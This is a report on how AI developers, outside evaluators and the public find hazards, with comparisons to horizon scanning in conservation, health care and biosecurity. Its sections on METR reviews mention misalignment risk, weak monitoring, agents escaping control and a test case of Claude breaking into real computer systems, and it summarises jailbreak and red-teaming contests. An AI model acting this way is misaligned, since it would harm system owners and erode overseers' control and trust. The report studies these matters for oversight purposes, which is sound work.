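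METR was more critical of Anthropic's next argument. In a February 2026 risk report, the company concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report and published a second review that took the planned changes into account.

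*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covered settings such as an AI company's own research. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

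METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities could be out of date within a few model releases.

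The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's staff had put the examples in the report themselves, so METR contributed a new assessment of them rather than a discovery, and it could share that assessment with the public without revealing the examples.

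### More access, and more redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would work with access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

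The first results appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

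Together with this assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is supposed to give it time to prepare. But the disagreement was about the level of a risk that Anthropic already tracked.

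OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, announced in November 2026. The four organisations are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments again focus on the developer's existing concerns, although people who spend months inside a company have a better chance of noticing other problems.

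Longer access also helps outside specialists find risks earlier. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) later argued that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for finding misalignment risks than tests of one model at its public release. Companies may use a model internally for months before they release it, so a test at release could come after some of the harm.

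### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its policy also allows redactions to comply with the law and protect people's privacy. Letting outsiders examine a model closely may also give them more opportunity to steal it or tamper with it.

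Some of these reasons are strong. For example, nobody should publish a working method for getting past safeguards against biological weapons. Commercial secrecy is harder to assess, because the company that benefits from it also decides what counts as sensitive. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

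In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science does not yet support talk of outside "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra argues that people cannot develop such standards while they have to trust opaque judgements. Secrecy also makes it harder to find hazards that nobody has listed yet, because the person who would recognise an odd piece of behaviour as a warning may not be among the few the company has given access.

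### Two direct comparisons

Anthropic has compared its own work with that of outsiders on one narrow task. It pays members of the public who find ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses as all the participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with the public programmes it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

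Anthropic judged this contest itself, but the result is plausible because the system had a precisely defined target and could try far more attacks than people could. This advantage disappears when nobody has named the hazard. Developers may therefore need fewer outsiders to test known safeguards, and could instead ask them what else might go wrong.

The other comparison was accidental. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. This is the clearest documented example here of a developer's own search overlooking something, although the hazard was not new and Anthropic's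 staff found the case themselves. They might not have looked at those records again if they had not been preparing to share them with METR.

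## What do users, affected groups and civil society notice?

Users and affected groups mostly describe specific, personal forms of hazards that experts have already named in general terms. Occasionally they describe a hazard missing from the main published lists, such as the grief people feel when a company shuts down their AI companion. Researchers have usually compared the public's answers with published lists rather than a developer's own list, so their studies cannot show whether a safety team had missed anything. Some of the best evidence on that question comes from Twitter users who tested a photo-cropping tool in 2020.

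### What people know without technical training

Users and affected groups can notice hazards that designers might not think to ask about. A reporter knows how tempting it is to publish an AI-written article unchecked when a deadline is close. Many people in India can guess someone's caste from their surname, so they might notice if a chatbot treated two surnames differently. A carer knows which patients will stop taking a medicine if an app confuses them.

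*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) discusses a government tool that helps inspectors choose which factories to visit. Its designers were presumably thinking about risk and public safety. Members of the public who read a description of the tool also thought about the workers. They pointed out that if an inspection closed a factory unnecessarily, people could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer.

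According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), members of the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report the harms they encounter. A developer who asks users about "misalignment" will probably learn less than one who asks about the last time the chatbot did something that worried them.

### Five ways of asking

In a structured survey, everyone answers the same questions, including some open-ended ones. A survey can reach hundreds of people cheaply, but the organisers usually can't ask respondents what they meant. Scenario writing gets more detail because each participant writes a short story about a technology causing harm and has to explain who did what and why.

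A community workshop brings together people who share a language, a job or a disability, and a facilitator can follow up on what they say. In a 2023 study by Google researchers, for example, people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan looked at AI-generated pictures of their own cultures and discussed what was wrong with the pictures.

In a user-led audit, people test a product already in use, often by changing one detail of a request and comparing the results. Public testing events give many people access to models for a limited time. Some organisers set the tasks, and others let participants choose what to look for.

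### Crowds, surveys and stories

Barnett and Diakopoulos reused comments that an earlier project had gathered to help journalists find stories about government algorithms. For each algorithm, five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a description, rated how strongly they agreed that it could have negative impacts on society, and explained their rating. After removing poor explanations, the researchers had 2,560 left, covering 745 algorithms. Software sorted these explanations into 53 topics, which the researchers merged into 21.

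On average, one reviewer raised three topics per tool, two together raised five, and five together raised 8.7. This supports asking several people, although many of the topics are not hazards. Three of the 21 topics only record whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral, and others are subjects such as education or possible benefits such as efficiency. Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that the extra reviewers may have added more volume than useful diversity.

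The researchers also compared the topics with a published list of six ethical concerns about algorithms. The crowd clearly covered one of the six, biased data, and loosely covered two more. It missed the other three, including the problem of tracing who is responsible when an algorithm causes harm. The comparison measures how much of an expert list the crowd reproduced, but the researchers did not count what the crowd added to it. Some of the gaps are explained by the wording of the task, which did not ask reviewers who should be held responsible.

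In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about harm. They surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Participants imagined an AI tool that could follow any instruction, and a more capable version five to ten years later. Each then chose a task that AI would change drastically and described what could happen if someone misused the AI, if it worked badly, and if nobody ever built it for that task.

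Social and psychological harms, such as manipulation and misinformation, appeared in 35% of the answers about misuse. Mun and colleagues compared the results with an expert list and concluded that the public had added some harms or described them in more detail, such as distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress. Few people mentioned these harms. About 6% of the answers on misuse involved distrust in institutions, and only 2%, or six people, described harms to progress. Yet harms to progress had the highest average severity of any theme, at 7.5 on an eight-point scale, and organisers who kept only the most common answers would have missed them.

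The coding method could also hide unusual answers. Three researchers wrote a set of codes from about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4 then applied these codes to the rest. An answer that fitted none of them could only be labelled "new code". This happened to 4.1% of the answers about the harm of not building a tool, which came from about 12 people. These answers were new to the codebook, but experts may already have thought of them.

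Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of EU countries to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time. They analysed 119 stories: 35 by news consumers, 41 by people who had worked in jobs such as journalism or marketing, and 43 by people in information technology. Two researchers independently coded 30 stories and agreed on a scheme. One of them then coded the rest, adding new codes where the scheme lacked them.

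What people wrote depended partly on their role. News consumers wrote more about well-being and trust, while hacking was raised mainly by people in technology. Content creators described many ways journalism could get worse, including a blurred line between articles and advertisements. One wrote about a journalist who must choose between using an unreliable AI tool and spending much longer on research. Kieslich and colleagues thought such moral trade-offs, and the economic pressure behind them, were missing from earlier assessments of AI's impact.

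None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harm, which several expert lists include, and people in the American survey rarely brought it up. Barnett and Diakopoulos's crowd, by contrast, discussed the environment in 43% of their comments, because many of the government tools dealt with issues such as pollution and hazardous waste. People seem to notice this kind of harm when the description points them to it, so an organiser should not take their silence as indifference.

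### Newer studies

Fröhling and colleagues, who compared people with simulated panels of AI agents, also found that the public and experts differed. Laypeople tended to describe risks to society as threats to a person, such as someone using an assisted-dying app against an unwilling victim. Expert raters found little that was new in either group's lists.

Researchers can also collect what people have already written. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a list of harms built from Reddit posts. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing. The list included grief over a discontinued AI companion, for which the researchers found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. The expert lists had better coverage of harms to society.

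Experts can also think of this hazard when they consider a particular product. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, specialists reviewing the AI toy suggested that children might grieve if the company stopped making or supporting it. Like the Reddit users, these specialists started from a specific relationship between a person and a machine, whereas general lists started from broad categories.

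| Study | Participants | Task | How researchers judged novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Diakopoulos | Five crowd workers per tool | Rate and explain possible harm from government tools | They checked only how much of an ethics list the crowd covered | No count of new hazards |
| Mun and colleagues | 295 people in the US | Describe harms from an imagined AI tool | Own comparison with an expert list | Three examples, no share |
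| Kieslich and colleagues | 119 EU residents | Write a story about AI and news | Own comparison with published lists | Some new aspects, no share |
| Fröhling and colleagues | 42 laypeople and 42 experts | Trace the consequences of four AI products | Ratings by 120 other experts | Mostly 1 to 2.3 out of 5 |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | Reddit users | None, as the posts already existed | Comparison with expert lists | At least one harm with no equivalent |

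### What counts as new

The share of hazards counted as new in a study depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide them. The Reddit study found four types of privacy harm, whereas the MIT AI Risk Repository has one category for privacy. A coder who compares broad categories will count none of the four as new, but one who requires a detailed match could count them all.

The "distrust" that Mun and colleagues reported raises the same problem. They compared their results with a 2023 list by Solaiman and colleagues, which already had a category called "trustworthiness and autonomy", according to Kieslich and colleagues. Distrust in doctors after an AI error might belong in that category or might be different enough to need its own.

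The choice of risk list also affects which user reports look new. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a widely used DeepMind taxonomy with six groups of risks, and a later taxonomy, written partly for the general public, that adds categories such as physical and psychological harm. A user's account of psychological harm might look new if it were compared only with the first.

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the public's answers with its own tests. Two people who don't know who proposed each hazard could independently judge whether any existing test would detect it.

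### What Twitter users found

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when the site's software cropped large photos, it often seemed to keep white faces in view and cut out Black ones. They tested this by posting long images with one face at each end, then swapping the faces. Twitter replied that it had checked the software for racial and gender bias before launch and found none. In May 2021, the company published a new analysis, which found that the software modestly favored white people over Black people and more strongly favored women over men. By then, Twitter had started showing many photos without cropping them.

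The company already knew that racial bias was a hazard and had tested for it, but users noticed a problem that its tests had missed. Users had an advantage because millions of them saw how the software treated ordinary photos.

Twitter then offered prizes for finding other harms. One entry showed that the software could crop out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and another found that it favoured Latin over Arabic script in images. These come closer to being unlisted hazards, since the company's published analysis had focused on race and gender. However, the winners were mostly researchers and others with technical skills, and a cropping tool can fail in far fewer ways than a chatbot.

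### Large public tests

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking conference, 2,244 people tested chatbots from eight AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 as successful attacks. Each participant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 preset challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The event therefore produced many examples of hazards the organisers had already named but gave participants little chance to name others.

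The 2024 event was more open because participants could report problems the organisers had not thought of. That year, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation. They were paid if they showed that the model's documentation gave users a wrong or incomplete picture of what it could do or how it might cause harm. A panel from the institute with authority over the documentation had to respond to the reports and decide which ones justified a change.

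Singapore held its own challenge in late 2024 with more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries, some of them specialists in language and culture. They looked for cultural bias in four models, using English and regional languages. About 69% of the successful attacks were in regional languages. A team that tested only in English would have missed these cases. But we can't tell whether the models were worse in regional languages without also knowing the number of attempts in each language.

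Later competitions have been much larger. In 2025, participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. This success rate is useful for measuring how well existing safeguards work. As with the first DEF CON event, the organisers had decided in advance what counted as a failure.

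### Checking chatbots' answers about an election

Civil society groups can also measure a known hazard when companies do not publish comparable figures. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. To reflect what voters really ask, the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

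In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

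Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the public website. This answers the main point of the objection, but publishing both sets of results side by side would settle it better.

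Other tests found similar problems but produced different figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, a broader category than wrong answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), published in The Washington Post, analysed more than 3,000 guides, including one from ChatGPT that listed a nonexistent Missouri Senate race.

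According to Schaul and Duncan, OpenAI and Anthropic had already arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, so none of these groups discovered that chatbots can give bad election advice. The nonprofit may have added most by comparing languages. For the same voting questions, 32% of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% in English. Developers could have run this check themselves, and perhaps some did, but a voter who speaks only Spanish cannot see what an English speaker gets.

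### Does the public only repeat the news?

Some of what people list clearly comes from public debate. All three of Kieslich and colleagues' groups wrote about disinformation and job losses, and the researchers suggest this is because both subjects are heavily discussed in public. In the American survey, nearly 6% of the answers about misuse mentioned human extinction, a risk few participants can have learned about from using a chatbot.

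The role-specific answers are harder to explain in this way. To get more of them, an organiser can recruit people from particular jobs or communities, ask what they have seen, and look first at the items that only one group mentioned. Reddit posts about personal experience have a similar advantage, though the events are hard to verify.

Participants may now ask a chatbot to do the task for them. Kieslich and colleagues disabled pasting into the text box but still removed 17 stories that showed signs of AI writing. Chatbots have become much better and more widely used since that 2023 survey, so a list that is supposed to come from the public may contain many suggestions from a chatbot.

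### Who takes part

People who volunteer for these exercises are not representative of the people a product may harm, and hackers at a conference are even less so. Of the 119 story writers in the news study, 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. Mun and colleagues balanced their sample by age and ethnicity but still relied on English speakers in the United States who were comfortable with an online survey platform.

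A skewed group of participants matters a great deal if a researcher wants to estimate how common a harm is. It matters less for identifying a harm, because a single person can report a hazard that everyone else has missed. But a skewed group will also miss some kinds of hazard more than others. Adding another thousand volunteers from the same website may do less to fix this than holding one workshop with people who never use the site.

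### When consultation is decoration

A company can hold a public workshop, publicise it and change nothing as a result. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review, sorts 56 studies that used scenarios by how much power participants had. The four levels, from least to most power, are consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the work. People who fill in a survey normally have no say in what happens to their answers.

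Defenders of participation can reply that even a simple consultation may produce useful ideas, and that people often do more than list harms. Many of the news stories included unprompted remedies, and *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) extends that work to who should take which actions. But these ideas don't help if the developer ignores them. A developer could answer the criticism that consultation is merely decorative by publishing each suggestion with its decision and reasons, unless doing so would help attackers.

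### What developers changed

The academic studies provide little evidence of practical effect. Barnett and Diakopoulos worked with tools already in use, and Mun and colleagues asked about imaginary ones, but neither paper reports that a developer changed a product because of what participants wrote.

The clearer cases include Twitter, which reduced its use of automatic cropping after the complaints, and the Allen Institute, which revised OLMo's documentation after the 2024 event. According to McQue, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but its statement does not show how much the nonprofit's test contributed.

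Anthropic has also used public input in training. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one of these principles to the model's written rules. The principle asks the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and Anthropic reported that adding it reduced stereotyping. Participants proposed principles rather than hazards, but the example shows that a suggestion from the public can reach a model that people use.

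There is no well-known case of a public consultation adding a risk to the safety framework of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Those frameworks focus on severe, large-scale harm, while most of the harms laypeople describe affect one person at a time. A user's warning about grief or a missed voting deadline is therefore more likely to lead to a new product test than a new framework entry.

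## Where other fields have tested these methods, how much did they catch and miss?

Researchers in conservation, health care and border biosecurity have checked old lists of expected developments against what happened. Some important developments appeared on the lists early, but many other listed items came to little. It is harder to say how much the lists missed, because most follow-up studies looked mainly at the listed items. Two studies of English hospital services did look for misses, and both found that experienced staff had overlooked dangers their own organisation had already recorded.

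### The first conservation scan, ten years later

In 2009, the first annual conservation scan used scoring and discussion to narrow participants' proposals to 15 issues. In 2019, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed what had happened to each one. They summarised the recent evidence, counted mentions in scientific papers and the news before and after the scan, and used Delphi-style rounds to score how much each issue's importance had changed.

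Five of the 15 issues had become prominent, including microplastics, lab-grown meat and collecting environmental data with mobile phones. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. The success rate is 33% if only the prominent issues count and 73% if the moderate ones count too. Collecting data by phone is an opportunity for conservation rather than a hazard, so not all of these successes were warnings.

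The review did not count misses, meaning issues that became important over the decade without appearing on the list. Its results help readers decide how far to trust an item on the list, but they don't show how complete the list was. The scan caught half of the new issues if ten became prominent in conservation during those years, but only a tenth if 50 did. To find out, someone who had never seen the list would have to write down the issues that became important and then compare the two lists. Checking participants' proposals that the group rejected in 2009 would also help.

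Sutherland led both the scan and the review, so the scan's organisers were partly assessing their own work. The article counts are a useful check on their judgement, although the published scan may have prompted some of the articles.

People who run scans often say that they are examining possible developments, not predicting the future. That is a fair defence for including the three issues that never emerged, as long as investigating them took few resources. But it doesn't excuse missed issues, because scans are meant to avoid surprises.

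### Who had already heard of microplastics?

A 2010 survey suggests that the scan told many conservationists something new. In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, Sutherland, Allison and colleagues asked representatives of conservation organisations, mostly senior scientists or managers, whether they had already heard of each of the 15 issues. Microplastics were new to 77% of them, and laboratory-grown meat was new to 54%.

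The paper names 12 organisations, but 13 people probably answered the awareness question. The 77% figure matches ten out of 13 and no whole number out of 12. All the other awareness figures also fit a group of 13, while the figures on what the organisations were working on fit a group of 12. Ten of 13 people, mostly in Britain, is a less impressive finding than "77% of conservation organisations", though it is still surprising for an issue that is now so well known.

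Three of the 12 organisations were already working on microplastics before the scan. The scan therefore spread a few specialists' warning to people who had not heard it, rather than discovering the problem. An outside panel could likewise tell an AI developer's staff about a hazard that is well known in another field.

The organisations also rated how urgently they needed to respond to each issue, from 1 (no plans to track it) to 6 (already committed to act). The table compares three issues that later became prominent with two that the organisations took very seriously at the time.

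| Issue | Had heard of it | Organisations already involved | Organisations planning to be involved | Median urgency (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microplastics | 23% | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| Laboratory-grown meat | 46% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Collecting data with mobile phones | 69% | 33% | 75% | 5 |
| Burying charcoal to store carbon | 85% | 50% | 92% | 5 |
| Moving species to new areas as the climate changes | 92% | 42% | 92% | 5 |

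In the first survey, hearing about microplastics did not lead any more organisations to plan work on them. When researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of all 15 issues in the scan had risen, most of all for microplastics and laboratory-grown meat. Involvement had grown most for microplastics and mobile sensing. There is no way to tell how much of this was due to the scan, since microplastics were often in the news by then.

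Two features of the exercise may be worth copying. Participants saw one another's ratings and could change their own, which substantially increased the action they expected to take on eight of the 15 issues. Each organisation also wrote down what would make it reconsider. Fauna & Flora International, for example, would upgrade microplastics if evidence appeared that they affect whole animal populations. An AI developer could do the same for each proposed hazard it has no time to study.

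### An early-warning system for health technologies

The National Horizon Scanning Centre gave Britain's health service early warning of new drugs, devices and other technologies that might have a large impact. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the centre's predictions the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test, comparing each one with experts' opinions of the technology's impact three to five years later.

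The paper's abstract gives percentages but not the counts behind them. The counts below are reconstructed. They reproduce all four published percentages and closely fit the published margins of uncertainty.

| | Large impact later | No large impact later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted a large impact | 5 (hits) | 31 (false alarms) | 36 |
| Centre did not | 2 (misses) | 84 (correct dismissals) | 86 |
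| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

Each of the four standard measures uses one row or one column of this table.

| Measure | What it answers | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of the important technologies did the centre flag? | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | What share of the unimportant ones did it dismiss? | 84 ÷ 115 | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | What share of its warnings were right? | 5 ÷ 36 | 14% | 6–30% |
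| Negative predictive value | What share of its dismissals were right? | 84 ÷ 86 | 98% | 92–99% |

The centre's estimated sensitivity was 71%, with an interval from 36% to 92%, so it may have been catching little more than a third of the technologies that mattered or nearly all of them. The interval is wide because, on these counts, only seven technologies turned out to matter. If the centre had missed one more, its sensitivity would have been 57%.

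The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because only a few of the technologies mattered. Someone who dismissed all 122 without reading about them would have been right 94% of the time. The small number that mattered also explains much of the low figure for correct warnings. Even so, a technology the centre flagged was about six times as likely to matter as one it dismissed, which is an achievement for a forecast several years ahead.

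The centre gave about six false alarms for every hit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each warning takes to check. If an AI developer can check a proposed hazard in two days, checking 36 takes 72 days, which is time very well spent if five turn out to be serious. If each check takes six months, the developer won't have time to do them all.

Simpson and colleagues judged the accuracy acceptable but raised two problems with their test. Expert opinion is an imperfect measure of what really happened, and a warning can reduce the impact it predicts, since an early-warning system exists partly to help control how a technology spreads. A good warning may therefore be counted as a false alarm. In addition, the centre could make predictions only about technologies it knew of. The two misses were presumably technologies it had looked at and judged unimportant, so the 71% does not account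 for any it never noticed.

### Invasive species that arrived on schedule

A newer test comes from biosecurity. In 2013, experts considered 591 non-native species not established in Great Britain and shortlisted 92 that might arrive within ten years, spread and harm wildlife. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of the 92 had arrived by the end of 2022. The experts' ranking helped predict arrivals, since 12 of the top 20 species arrived (60%), compared with 19 of the other 72 (26%). The arrival rate varied widely between groups, with 78% of the land invertebrates on the list arriving but only 11% of the freshwater ones.

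A species was more likely to arrive if it had reached Britain before or already lived in many nearby countries. The scan therefore worked best for hazards that had already appeared in or near Britain. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a failure that has already affected a rival's model.

Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) question this way of measuring success in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*. Once a species is listed, people look harder for it and are more likely to find it. Experts often choose species because they are already invasive elsewhere, so the prediction partly repeats existing knowledge. The arrival of a listed species also does not show that the list prevented any damage. To show that, researchers would have to compare outcomes, such as response time, with what would have happened without a scan.

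A method that starts from known invaders also misses species with no record of invading elsewhere. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024) reports that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had never been known to establish themselves in another region, so nobody could have found them in a database of past invasions. An AI team that compiles its list from incident reports and published risk taxonomies will likewise miss hazards that appear in neither, however carefully it ranks the entries.

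Automated searching has not solved the problem. Hulme describes PREDICT, an American programme that combined internet monitoring with sampling of wild animals to give early warning of diseases that might pass to people. It failed to do so and closed after a decade, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic began. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, the software that alerted Australia to the oyster virus, has also become obsolete, which Hulme attributes to high costs and a low success rate. A single success, such as the oyster alert, is therefore a poor guide to how well a system works overall.

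### Two similar teams, two different lists

Unlike these studies, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) shows what happens when two groups search for hazards in the same place at the same time. The two teams examined a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. Both worked through the same diagram of the service on the same day, with the same facilitators.

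One team used a structured "what if" method, in which the facilitators ask at each step what would happen if something went wrong. The other used a form of failure mode and effects analysis, listing the ways each step could fail and scoring how likely and severe each failure is. The first session took two hours and the second took six. Two researchers then compared the lists.

| | "What if" team | Failure-mode team |
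|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched by the other team | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

Even with partial matches included, each team found less than half of what the other had listed. The teams also differed on serious failures. The failure-mode team gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the failures it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the other team's list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

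The teams used different methods and had different amounts of time, and either difference could explain part of the gap. Who was on each team probably matters too. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two hospital teams applied the same method to the same process and identified few of the same risks.

Both teams also missed problems the service already knew about. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key weakness, but it hardly appeared on either list. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the service takes blood samples. The failure-mode team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list.

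Some of these gaps arose because both panels used the same diagram, which showed only the parts of the process that the service controlled, while the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Two panels of AI experts could make the same mistake if a developer gave both a description of its chatbot that omitted other companies' products running on it. Potts and colleagues recommend recording concerns that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly, which would at least have kept the point about patients' understanding on record.

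### What the incident reports already showed

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams' predictions with real incidents. In 2009, the teams, from two large teaching hospitals in the same trust, listed what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009 and found 22 within the scope of the exercise.

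The two teams of hospital staff had considered how patients receive these drugs, and they had named the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). They had not foreseen the other nine. Seven of these were omitted doses, the most common type of incident reported, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drip instead of a tablet.

Because the incidents were already on file, this tested how much the teams covered, not whether they could predict new incidents. They could have found the missing hazard by reading their own hospitals' reports. A developer should therefore search its own complaints and incident records before paying for a panel.

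The reports are an incomplete benchmark because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems captured about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. The teams may have foreseen a larger or smaller share of the unreported incidents.

In the same study, Shebl and colleagues sent the finished analysis to 56 health professionals who had not taken part and reminded them weekly for three weeks. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One said the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. Another questioned the scoring, and the third had nothing to add. Only one of the 56 people gave a useful reply, but asking them took little more than a few emails, and the gaps were serious.

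### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two lists of hazards gives a rough idea of how many are on neither. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

With hazards, the first team's list is the first catch and the second team's list is the second. If the first team lists n1 hazards, the second lists n2 and the two lists share m, then m ÷ n2 estimates the share of all hazards that the first team found. The estimated total, N, is therefore:

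N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

For the warfarin teams, n1 is 61 and n2 is 72. The value of m depends on how strictly the researchers define a match. The table uses the 16 full and 14 partial matches counted on the longer list.

| What counts as shared | m | Risks on at least one list | Estimated total | Estimated to be on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and partial matches | 30 | 103 | 146 | 43 |
| Full matches, with partial ones counted as half | 23 | 110 | 191 | 81 |
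| Full matches only | 16 | 117 | 275 | 158 |

Potts and colleagues counted partial matches as half and used a slightly different formula, which gave a total of 190. Even the most generous definition of a match leaves about 43 risks that neither team listed, and the strictest leaves nearly four times as many. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first and settled the final counts through discussion. The estimate therefore depends on many small decisions about wording, such as whether "unaware of patient transport needs" is the same risk as failing to identify a patient's special requirements.

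Other problems tend to make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that the two teams worked independently, but they had the same facilitators. A facilitator who heard a risk in the morning may unintentionally steer the afternoon team towards it, which increases the overlap (m) and lowers the estimate (N). The facilitators knew about this danger and tried to avoid it.

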